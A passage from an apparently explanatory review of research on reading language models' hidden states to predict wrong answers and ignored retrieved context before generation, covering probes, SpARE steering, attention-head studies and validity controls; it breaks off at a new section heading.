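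The text-only predictor had probably learned which trivia questions tend to be hard, and those patterns may not help with birth years or Olympic results. Results from a more flexible version, which combined many decision trees, support this explanation. It raised the AUROC on TriviaQA to between 0.834 and 0.898, higher than the direction's AUROC for all six models, but did worse than the logistic regression on all 18 new factual comparisons.

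A developer with thousands of labelled questions like those users will ask may therefore do better with a text-only predictor, which also works on models whose weights are secret. Hidden states seem more useful when the questions will differ from the training data. The difference also suggests that the direction carries some information about the model itself, although this comparison cannot show how much of the score reflects the question's general difficulty.

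### Training data and layers

Finding the direction takes little training data. A direction computed from 160 TriviaQA questions was already useful, and one computed from 2,560 performed about as well as one computed from all 48,540. Larger models needed fewer examples. Most of the computation is in running the language model to collect hidden states and answers, since computing the direction took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

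Early layers performed poorly. AUROC on TriviaQA rose until about the middle of each model and then levelled off. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 22 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing a layer separately for each new dataset usually raised AUROC only slightly, but for Llama 3.3 70B on single operations it rose from 0.835 to 0.979.

The choice of training questions matters more. The researchers also learned a direction from each of the narrower datasets and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most were nearly perpendicular, although each predicted errors reasonably well on its own dataset. Only the directions from cities and birth years had much in common with each other and with the one from TriviaQA.

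In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so we would expect this result if the probe had learned different cues from each narrow dataset, such as the kinds of Olympic event that a model tends to get wrong. The TriviaQA direction transferred best overall, probably because TriviaQA's questions are too varied for any single cue of this kind to work on all of them.

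### Refusals and uncertainty

The prompts asked for answers in a fixed format, but some models still replied "I don't know" to some questions. These questions scored lowest along the TriviaQA direction, below those the models attempted and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also represents confidence. However, they counted "I don't know" replies as wrong answers when computing μ_false, so these questions may score low partly because of how the direction was computed.

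Individual examples also suggest that this direction tracks the model's confidence. When Mistral 7B gave people's birth years, its highest-scoring right answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers was 1892 for the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. A detector that uses this direction may therefore miss errors about famous people for whom the model has only an approximate date.

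Ferrando and colleagues found a related signal with a sparse autoencoder, which they also used to find known-entity and unknown-entity features. For this signal, they read the hidden state after the whole question, at a formatting token just before the answer, in the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B. They excluded refusals, so the feature had to separate questions the model answered correctly from those it answered incorrectly.

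For each feature, they compared its average activation before right and wrong answers:

t = (average before right answers − average before wrong answers) / √(variance before right answers / number right + variance before wrong answers / number wrong)

A difference in averages counts for more when the activations vary little or there are many examples. As before, the researchers chose the feature that did best on its weakest type of entity. They left out basketball players because the model refused nearly all questions about them.

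On test questions, the chosen feature at layer 13 of 18 predicted with an AUROC of 0.732 and an F1 of 0.72 whether the model would answer correctly. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

### Why multi-step arithmetic is harder

The same direction predicts success at single operations, so the failure on GSM8K is not a general problem with numbers. More training data does not help, and neither does choosing the layer with hindsight, which still leaves the AUROC between 0.548 and 0.678.

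Part of the problem is that the direction comes from trivia. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned a direction from GSM8K itself, it classified answers with 65% to 67% accuracy, compared with about 50% for the TriviaQA direction. The hidden states therefore contain some information about success on these problems, but mostly along a different direction. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar effect with fine-tuned models, where the AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752 when they trained the predictor on arithmetic, programming and sentence completion as well as trivia, though still not on GSM8K.

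Even a predictor trained on math problems has less information to use than one trained on factual questions. To recall a birth year, the model has to retrieve one fact, and the strength of its association with the name is available early. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, so the model has to work out 24 before it can add the two numbers. The solved examples in the prompt gave only a final number, so the models had to solve the problems without writing any steps, and they got 11% to 44% of them right. Although the prompt fully determines the answer under greedy decoding, a probe can use only what the model has computed by the layer it reads.

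In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether ten sampled answers would disagree in meaning, not whether they would be wrong. In most tests on factual questions, the probe passed an AUROC of 0.65 within the first 5% of the layers. On GSM8K, it passed 0.65 only 30% to 60% of the way through the model, and its best AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.75.

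The early signal for factual questions may come from their wording, since a predictor based on word frequencies did as well as the probe in 9 of 11 cases. On GSM8K math problems, the probe beat that predictor in every model tested, so the model's own processing seems to add more there. This contrast does not extend to the hardest competition problems, where the signal appeared nearly as early as for factual questions. The researchers have no confirmed explanation.

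Prediction is also harder when the model writes out its reasoning, because the prompt's hidden states cannot reflect mistakes the model makes later. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model, sampling its words, gets each step right 90% of the time, so that it solves the problem on 59% of attempts (0.9⁵). A perfect detector could read this 59% from the prompt, but not which attempts will succeed. If every problem in a dataset were like this one, the detector's AUROC would be 0.5.

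When Kadavath and colleagues added hints to GSM8K problems, P(IK), the predicted probability that the model knows the answer, generally rose as the hints revealed more of a correct solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised P(IK), but by less.

Some answers that depend on two facts can be read from the model before it writes any reasoning. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that for one question to Gemma-3-4B, two methods read "Canberra" as the top word at the question mark, from layer 25 or 27 of 34. The model wrote the intermediate step, "Australia", only later. Other answers form during the reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) gives examples in which a probe's accuracy at predicting the final answer jumps partway through the written steps. A detector that reads only the prompt should do better on problems where the answer is available before the reasoning starts.

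### Probes trained on mathematics and reasoning models

Later studies trained probes directly on mathematical problems. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would solve problems correctly when reasoning step by step. Each of the three problem collections had equal numbers of successes and failures for each model. A small neural network that read the model's hidden states at the last prompt token was right 60% to 76.4% of the time. BERT, an older language model that saw only the text, was right 53.5% to 69.1% of the time. Using the hidden states improved accuracy for all six pairings of model and collection, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points.

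Waiting for more of the reasoning did not always improve these predictions. On Olympiad problems, prediction accuracy for Llama was 76.4% before the first word and 75.9% after the complete solution. On algebra problems from the AQuA dataset, it rose from 60% to 69.4%.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, linear probes trained on mathematics reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.85, averaged over three sets of problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with greedy decoding, the probe scored 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based on word frequencies and 0.61 for question length. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, question length did better than the probe (0.73 versus 0.68).

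Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, has a setting for how much it reasons before answering:

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUROC of linear probe | AUROC of small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

One likely reason is that more of the computation that decides the outcome now happens after the prompt. The neural network's 0.76 at high effort shows that some information about success is still present at the prompt, in a form that a linear probe cannot read. But at high effort the neural network was worse than the linear probe at predicting the model's success rate over several attempts at competition problems, with a rank correlation of 0.11 against 0.40.

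The same hidden states predicted how hard students had found the competition problems, with a rank correlation of 0.83 even at high effort. The model also wrote more on problems that students found hard, including ones it could reliably solve. A probe trained on human difficulty ratings could therefore flag many questions that a reasoning model will answer correctly.

Other researchers wait until the model has begun reasoning to make a prediction, so the warning comes a little later. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) predicted whether the answer would be right from the hidden state after the first written step. The AUROC was 0.787 for Qwen2.5-3B, though this estimate is imprecise, and 0.686 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For Qwen2.5-3B, a classifier given only the text of that step reached 0.59.

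A reading taken early in the model's reasoning can also distinguish between attempts at the same question, which no reading of the prompt can do. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on logic puzzles with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe predicted success from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, with an AUROC of 0.758. Predictions based on the probabilities the model gave its own words reached only 0.515.

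On a second set of puzzles, those probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe. But in 73 pairs of attempts at the same puzzle, where one succeeded and the other failed, the probe gave the successful attempt the higher score 74% of the time. The same comparison on GSM8K was inconclusive because the model solved about 95% of the problems, which left too few failures.

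## Detecting that information in the prompt will be ignored

A model can give a wrong answer because a fact it learned in training has since changed. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football world champions. A model trained before July 2026 will have learned that Argentina hold the title, which was true until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. Suppose someone asks this model who the champions are, and a search tool adds a report of that final to the prompt.

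Before the model answers, a detector could look for a sign that the report contradicts what the model learned. It could also try to predict whether the answer will come from the report or from the model's weights. Only predicting the source can warn of context override, because a model may register the contradiction and still correctly answer "Spain". Researchers sometimes treat the two as one problem.

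An override is also not always an error. In the last two rows of this table, someone asks who won in 2022, and the search tool returns a page that falsely names France:

| Retrieved statement | Model's answer | Conflict with memory | Override | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain won in 2026 (true) | Spain | Yes | No | No |
| Spain won in 2026 (true) | Argentina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France won in 2022 (false) | France | Yes | No | Yes |
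| France won in 2022 (false) | Argentina | Yes | Yes | No |

A perfect conflict detector gives the same result in all four rows, while a perfect source predictor identifies the two overrides. However, one of those overrides gives the right answer. Deciding which overrides to prevent also requires some reason to trust the document more than the model.

### Whether the model registers a conflict

Zhao and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B to detect when a passage in the prompt conflicts with the model's closed-book answer. Each question appeared once with a passage that supported that answer and once with a passage that contradicted it. The probes used the model's activations at the last prompt token to predict which kind of passage the prompt contained. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and tested it on new questions.

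In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes for the early layers were no better than guessing on NQ-Swap. Accuracy began to rise at about layer 8, reached about 90% at layer 14 and then declined slightly. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern on NQ-Swap and two other conflict datasets, with a peak at layer 13 or 14. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise towards the middle layers in Gemma2-9B. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio, 2025) describes a repeat of the Llama3-8B experiment in which accuracy was lower, at about 80%, also in the middle layers.

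The late start is plausible, because the last prompt token has to receive information about both answers before it can reflect a disagreement between them. But the probe may only be detecting that the passage is odd, which it could do even if the model never compared the passage with a stored fact. NQ-Swap changes only the answer in each passage, so a passage can end up describing the United States declaring war on Taiwan. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) points out that the rest of such a passage still fits the original answer, which makes the passage less plausible. One way to check would be to swap names in passages about facts the model never learned, because those passages would be just as odd but would not contradict the model's memory.

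Retrieved documents can also contradict each other. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models sets of five documents that contained one answer to a question, two contradictory answers or no answer. They replaced all real names so that the models could not answer from memory. A linear probe on the last prompt token identified the type of set with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91, compared with 0.33 for guessing and 0.36 for a classifier based on word frequencies.

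The models often failed to act on this information. The researchers tried four prompts that told the model to say when it could not answer or when the documents disagreed. With these prompts, OLMo-3.1-32B correctly handled 44% of the contradictory sets on average, while the probe identified 90%. A system that uses retrieval could run such a probe to catch contradictory documents, but the probe would not show whether the model is about to ignore them all.

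### Which source the answer will come from

Zhao and colleagues took only the prompts with a contradicting passage, grouped them by the source of the model's answer, and trained new probes to tell the two groups apart. In Llama3-8B, these source probes improved until layer 16, slightly later than the conflict probes. The researchers conclude that the model registers the conflict before it selects a source. The order of the peaks fits this conclusion, but it only shows the layer at which a linear probe can most easily read each kind of information.

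They also found a difference that does not require a trained probe. When Llama3-8B was about to use the passage, its hidden states in layers 20 to 30 were more "skewed", meaning that a few of the numbers in the vector were much larger than the rest. One of their three measures of this is kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (hᵢ − m)⁴ / [average of (hᵢ − m)²]²

Here hᵢ is one number in the hidden state and m is the mean of those numbers. For example, a state with four 1s and four −1s has a mean of 0. Its average square and average fourth power are both 1, so its kurtosis is 1. A state with one 2, one −2 and six zeros also has a mean of 0 and an average square of 1, but its average fourth power is 32/8 = 4, so its kurtosis is 4. The two vectors have the same length, but in the second, all of it comes from two numbers. In the experiments, too, the overall size of the hidden states did not differ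 significantly between the two groups.

Llama2-7B showed the same pattern from layer 17, and the pattern held on other datasets. However, Zhao and colleagues compared the averages of two groups and did not report how often skewness alone would predict the source correctly. Skewness values for individual questions can overlap a lot between the groups even when the averages clearly differ.

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) asked four models to complete simple facts and recorded the answers. They then put a contradictory statement, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", before the same query. Each statement used an answer to which the model had assigned a very low probability. Linear probes on the MLP and attention outputs predicted whether the model would repeat the statement's answer or give its original one.

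The researchers sorted the facts into eight groups, such as geography, religion and media, and tested each probe on a group that was absent from its training data. The test sets contained equal numbers of answers from each source, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The highest accuracy was 87%, for a probe on layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B at the end of the query, just before the answer. The probes had learned something that applies to more than one kind of fact.

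The probes also did better than chance at the word "Japan", before the model reached the query. Tighidet and colleagues take this as a sign that early detection is possible. The probes might also be detecting how much the model has learned about Elvis Presley, which affects whether it will rely on what it learned. As a control, they probed the first token of the prompt and found accuracy near 50%. This doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the first token is often only part of a name.

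A probe that is 87% accurate on balanced data would also raise many false alarms in practice. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues cite earlier research in which most models used their stored knowledge in fewer than 10% of conflicts. Suppose a system meets 1,000 conflicts, the model ignores the document in 100 of them, and the probe is right 87% of the time whichever source the model uses. The probe would catch 87 of the 100 overrides but also flag 117 of the 900 cases in which the model follows the document, so only 43% of its warnings would be correct.

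### Changing the source with SpARE

A source probe shows only a correlation, so Zhao, Devoto and colleagues tested for a causal effect with SpARE, a method that edits the hidden state to make the model rely on either the prompt or its own knowledge. SpARE uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, which Ferrando and colleagues also used for known and unknown entities.

SpARE starts with the hidden states at the last prompt token for questions with a contradicting passage, sorted by the source of the model's answer. For each feature, it calculates the mutual information between the feature's activation, Z, and the source, Y:

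I(Z; Y) = sum over all z and y of P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z) P(y))]

The mutual information is zero if a feature's activation is independent of whether the answer comes from the passage or from memory. It is one bit, the maximum for two sources, if the sources are equally common and the feature is active before every answer from the passage but never before an answer from memory. SpARE keeps the features with the highest mutual information, about 0.05% of those in the edited layers of Gemma2-9B, and assigns each to the source for which its average activation is higher.

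To make the model use its stored knowledge, SpARE weakens the passage features and strengthens the memory features:

amount to remove = the smaller of the feature's current activation and its average before passage answers

amount to add = the feature's average before memory answers minus its current activation, or zero if that is negative

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × (added features − removed features)

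For example, if a passage feature has an activation of 3 and an average of 2, SpARE removes 2. If a memory feature has an activation of 0.5 and an average of 2, SpARE adds 1.5. The constant α scales the whole edit and was about 2 for the Llama models. To make the model follow the passage instead, SpARE subtracts from the memory features and adds to the passage features.

The table gives the share of NQ-Swap questions on which each model gave the stored answer or the passage's answer, before and after SpARE steered it towards that answer:

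| Model | Stored answer, before | Stored answer, after | Passage's answer, before | Passage's answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 26.6% | 47.5% | 42.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 22.2% | 43.8% | 41.7% | 69.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.3% | 44.1% | 46.0% | 73.8% |

Before steering, almost a third of Llama3-8B's answers matched neither source, so steering towards the passage may have corrected other mistakes as well as overrides. Putting solved examples in the prompt to show which source to use worked almost as well as steering, reaching 43.7% for stored answers and 73.4% for the passage's answers in the same model. Removing one source's features without adding the other's made the model give neither answer. Adding features without removing any worked worse than not steering.

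These results are good evidence that editing the selected features can change which source the model uses. They are weaker evidence that the features normally determine the source, because the edits are larger than the differences that SpARE measures. Che and Li found that a strong edit to the unknown-entity feature can change a model's behaviour even when a change within the feature's usual range barely does.

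Zhao, Devoto and colleagues also ran the conflict probe on the edited states. Steering Llama3-8B towards its stored answer made the conflict harder to detect with the probe, while steering it towards the passage made the conflict easier to detect. If unedited states behave in the same way, the conflict signal will tend to be weaker when the model is about to ignore the passage. A system that warns only when the signal is strong could then miss these cases.

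Steering towards the passage at layer 15 also made the hidden states more skewed from about layer 19, and steering towards memory made them less skewed. Skewness therefore seems to result from which source the model uses.

### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for the parts of the model that supply the competing answers. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" and used only countries whose capitals the model knew. As in ordinary recall, information about the question reached the last prompt token first. Later attention layers brought in the possible answers.

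When GPT-2 XL was about to answer from memory, blocking the last token's attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, and blocking its attention to "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less likely. The model was therefore getting its stored answer from the country's name and the competing answer from the city's name.

The researchers estimated how much each answer depended on each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads. Some of the later heads, which they called memory heads, mainly retrieved stored facts, while others, called context heads, mainly copied from the prompt. Across eight models, disabling one set of heads raised the average share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and disabling another set raised the average share from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

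Heads can change roles depending on the prompt, so a detector can't simply compare the activity of the two sets. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found this in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, using Gemma-2B and the same kind of question about capitals. Some of their prompts contained a single false sentence, and others expanded it into a coherent paragraph. They ranked the heads by how much switching each one off raised the probability of the prompt's answer when the prompt contained the single sentence. For two of the top four heads, switching the head off lowered that probability when the prompt contained a paragraph. Switching off one of these two heads raised the probability by 0.13 with the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

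Four heads in one model are a small sample, but the same study found other signs that heads do not act independently. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the probability of the true capital was 0.03. Intervening on the three best heads raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the ten best only raised it to 0.14. Li and colleagues' steering method therefore uses only heads that help under every type of conflict they test.

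The competition may also begin before these later heads. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) reports that when the prompt names an entity in text, early attention to the surrounding context suppresses the MLPs that normally add stored facts about it. Blocking that attention shifted the model strongly towards its stored answer. The model then follows the document partly because it has recalled less about the entity.

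A detector that monitors a fixed list of attention heads could therefore fail when the documents become longer or more persuasive. A probe on the hidden state does not require selecting heads, but if it was trained only on single false sentences, it still has to be tested on longer passages.

### What makes override more likely

Some of the risk that a model will ignore information in the prompt can be estimated without looking inside the model. Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, grouped by the subject's Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often the fact appeared in the training data. The prompt contained a one-sentence document with a false answer, such as the wrong director of a film. In one condition, the model was given only the document and the question. In another, it had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. In a third,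 which used 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction to rely on its own knowledge.

| Share of answers that followed the document | Document alone, obscure subjects | Document alone, famous subjects | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
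| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Llama was the only model that often did not follow the document when given it alone. Once they had committed to an answer, four of the five models kept it much more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. The instruction had the largest effect. All five models followed the document essentially every time when instructed to answer only from it, compared with 6% to 71% of the time when instructed to use their own knowledge.

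A low figure can have causes other than an override. After committing to an answer, DeepSeek gave replies that matched neither source about a quarter of the time. The models also got only 40% to 62% of the questions right without a document, so some of the answers they kept were wrong. Llama's correct answers were harder to displace than its wrong ones. When the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer, it followed the document on 57% of the questions it had originally got right and 83% of those it had got wrong.

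The way a document is written also affects whether a model ignores it. Jeripity Venkata contrasts two earlier studies. In one, models ignored documents with swapped names, as in NQ-Swap, about 47% of the time. In the other, fluent passages written to support the false answer led models to give that answer about 96% of the time. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models and found that, in every one, a coherent paragraph made the false answer more probable than a single false sentence did.

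Fouilhé and colleagues found that other influences were less consistent. Larger models generally relied more on memory, partly because they knew more of the facts. In 17 of the 31 models, false claims about the capitals of frequently mentioned countries were clearly less persuasive, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3-32B. Training after pretraining made Qwen3 models rely less on memory and the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 rely more on it. Changing only the wording of the query, for example from a question to a sentence beginning "Of course", could change the share of answers from memory by 80 percentage points or more. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In some other models, the same text had the opposite effect.

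In the football example, these findings suggest that the model's strong association with Argentina's famous 2022 win could override the retrieved report. The risk would be higher if the model had said "Argentina" earlier in the conversation, and much lower if the prompt told it to answer only from the report. A source probe is worth running only if it predicts better than these visible clues, so it should be compared with a baseline that uses the subject's popularity and the wording of the prompt.

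### Whether conflict probes transfer to new tasks

A developer would probably train a conflict probe on a public dataset such as NQ-Swap and then use it on other data. To test this, Yen trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states from NQ-Swap and applied it to the biographies in which one year had been altered. The probe had to distinguish the 108 claims in which the model had restored the original year from the 62 in which it had copied the altered one.

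The AUROC was 0.98 at the last layer but 0.53 at layer 22. The 0.98 is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because many random directions also separated these two small groups of claims well. At the last layer, 95% of random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91, and an AUROC of 0.09 separates the groups as well as 0.91 does, with the labels reversed. Random directions may do well because the groups differ in many ways.

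Testing 21 layers also makes it more likely that a probe will score well at one of them by chance. After Yen corrected for this, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer. It no longer did so when the random directions followed the same pattern of variation as the hidden states for the claims. Probes trained directly on the claims scored 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer, which again shows that the two groups are easy to separate.

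The test also differed from the probe's training. On NQ-Swap, the probe was trained to detect whether a passage contradicts the model's memory. All 170 test claims came from biographies with an altered year, and they differed in whether the model had used the biography or its memory. The probe was applied at the end of each claim, after the model had written the year, so even a convincing score would not have shown that it could predict an override in advance.

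Laraspata and colleagues applied conflict probes trained on NQ-Swap in Llama3-8B to three collections of answers, most of them labelled as hallucinated or correct. They put each question and its answer in the prompt, expecting a false answer to contradict what the model knew. The AUROC stayed close to 0.5. This is not very surprising, because a false answer conflicts with the model's memory only if the model knows the right one, so a hallucination that comes from missing knowledge creates no conflict to detect.

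The best evidence of transfer is still the 87% that Tighidet and colleagues obtained on unfamiliar groups of facts, using probes that predicted the source directly. But their prompts kept the same short format throughout, so this tested a much smaller change than moving from one-sentence facts to the long documents that a search tool might return.

### Detectors that wait for the answer

Several well-known detectors of ignored context examine an answer that the model has already started or finished. ReDeEP, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for heads that fail to retain information from the prompt and for MLPs that add too much stored knowledge. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives the formula for the MLP part, called the parametric knowledge score:

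score at one layer = JSD(predictions before the MLP, predictions after the MLP)

ReDeEP calculates this score by converting the hidden states before and after the MLP into probabilities for the next token. It then measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero if they are identical. A large score means that the MLP changed the prediction a lot, which ReDeEP treats as a sign of stored knowledge. A detector could compute this score at the last prompt token, but ReDeEP scores the tokens of the response.

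The detector in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also judges a generated answer, using sparse autoencoder features from the answer's tokens. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) estimates reliance on the prompt from parts of the hidden state that have little direct effect on the output probabilities. Its detector needs only one pass through the model and no trained probe. However, a single-pass detector can still run after the answer is finished.

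Lookback Lens cannot work before generation at all. For each attention head, it calculates how much attention goes to the prompt and how much to the words the model has generated so far:

lookback ratio = attention to prompt / (attention to prompt + attention to generated words)

A classifier uses these ratios to predict whether the answer is faithful to the prompt. Before the model has generated anything, the second term in the denominator is zero, so the ratio is 1 for every head, whether the model is about to answer "Spain" or "Argentina".

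## Checking that the probe reads the model and not the question

A probe can predict a model's errors without using anything about what the model knows. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 science questions and 30 of 100 history questions. A predictor that uses only the subject, and gives every history question the same higher risk score, has an AUROC of 0.81. The 80 failures and 120 successes form 9,600 pairs. The failure gets the higher score in 6,300 of them (70 history failures × 90 science successes), and the scores tie in another 3,000. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600. On the history questions alone, the predictor is no better than guessing, because they all get the same score.

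The hidden state at the last prompt token reflects the question's subject, length and wording, so a probe can take the same shortcut. Six controls help to show how much of its score comes from such cues. The simplest come first:

| Control | What the tester does | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Always predicts the more common outcome | High accuracy that comes only from one outcome being common |
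| Prompt-only baselines | Trains predictors on the question's text, from its length up to a learned text encoder | Any cue in the text that those predictors can find |
| Untrained model | Fits the probe to the same architecture with random weights | Information about the input words that survives in any network |
| Shuffled labels | Refits the probe after randomly reassigning the labels | A testing procedure that gives high scores when there is nothing to learn |
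| Matched difficulty | Compares successes and failures on equally hard questions, or on the same question | Differences in difficulty |
| Transfer without refitting | Applies the finished probe to a new dataset | Cues that work only on the original dataset |

### Predictors that see only the question

Beating a weak prompt-only baseline proves little, so a tester should try several of increasing strength. The simplest uses only the prompt's length. To remove the effect of length, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* predicted each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers from the prompt's length and subtracted the prediction. A probe trained on the remainder had an AUROC of 0.842, slightly below the original 0.881. However, this correction removes only the linear effect of length, and the programming tasks also varied in difficulty.

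Stronger baselines use word frequencies or a text encoder. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, for example, compared their probe with an embedding-based predictor. In an early check, *FactCheckmate* (2024) reports that classifying the questions alone gave an accuracy close to 50%. This suggested that the question's text hardly matters, and the paper concludes that difficulty did not explain its probe's success.

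Other datasets gave a different result. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters to predict which questions Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The encoder is too small to store many facts and has no access to Llama's hidden states, but its AUROC was still between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

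Several shortcuts could explain these scores. Llama's accuracy varied widely between subjects. Some questions offered only two answers, so a guess was right half the time. Others had incomplete answer lists. For example, a dataset that accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field marks other correct answers wrong. A predictor can learn which types of question have this problem.

Seo and colleagues estimate how much a probe learns from the model by subtracting the text encoder's AUROC from the probe's. On the ParaRel facts, the encoder scored 0.83 and the probe 0.89. When the test questions came from subjects absent from the training data, the scores dropped to 0.58 and 0.70, but the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13. On a dataset of longer answers, the same change cut the lead from 0.15 to 0.07.

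The subtraction is a rough estimate, because information from the question and from the model can overlap. It also leaves little room for the probe to improve on an encoder that already scores 0.83. A simpler signal from the model did slightly better than the probe on the unfamiliar ParaRel subjects. The researchers prompted Llama to answer in one word and used the highest probabilities it assigned to possible first tokens, which gave an AUROC of 0.73.

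### Untrained models and shuffled labels

A probe can extract some information even from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for small groups of hidden-state dimensions that correspond to recognisable concepts. The average score was 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in versions with random weights. The random versions scored above 0.5 because similar input words start with similar vectors, and random layers preserve some of that similarity.

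If an error probe does as well on an untrained network as on the trained model, it is probably using only the input words. Hernandez and colleagues made this comparison for REMEDI. A better score on the trained model shows that training contributed something, but this could still be general information about which questions are hard.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a shuffled-label control, which randomly permutes the training labels but leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged. A probe trained on the shuffled labels should score at chance. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes detected with at least 99% accuracy whether a vision-language model had received a normal image. With random labels, their average accuracy was about 48%.

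A probe trained on shuffled labels can still score above chance. When Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, the probes with shuffled labels were right 33% to 42% of the time, although chance was 28%. Kirin did not find the cause and compared each real probe with its own shuffled version instead of with chance. One real probe was right 40% of the time, which was 12 points above chance but only 6 points above its shuffled version.

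Shuffling the labels cannot show whether a probe relies on question difficulty, because it removes the labels' correlation with difficulty along with every other correlation. A probe that only recognises whether a question is about history would also pass this control.

### Comparing equally difficult questions

A tester can also control for difficulty by using another model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. Some probes used the target's own hidden states, while others used those of a different model given the same question. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

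On the full test sets, the other models' hidden states usually predicted the target model's success about as well as the target's own hidden states did. This is expected because any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions. Anything in Gemma's hidden states that predicts Gemma's success will therefore usually predict Llama's too.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes on the target's own hidden states did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. The advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts. On math questions, they had no consistent advantage at any layer.

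This is evidence that probes can detect something specific to the model, but the 5% is hard to interpret because any sign that the other model will succeed is also a sign that the target will fail, which puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. All the probes were also much less accurate on these questions than on the full test sets.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found little sign that larger models have privileged knowledge of their own correctness. After fine-tuning on questions and answers, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. Qwen may have done better because it knew more of the right answers, but the paper reached the same conclusion after also testing with the answers hidden to remove this advantage.

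### Comparing attempts at the same question

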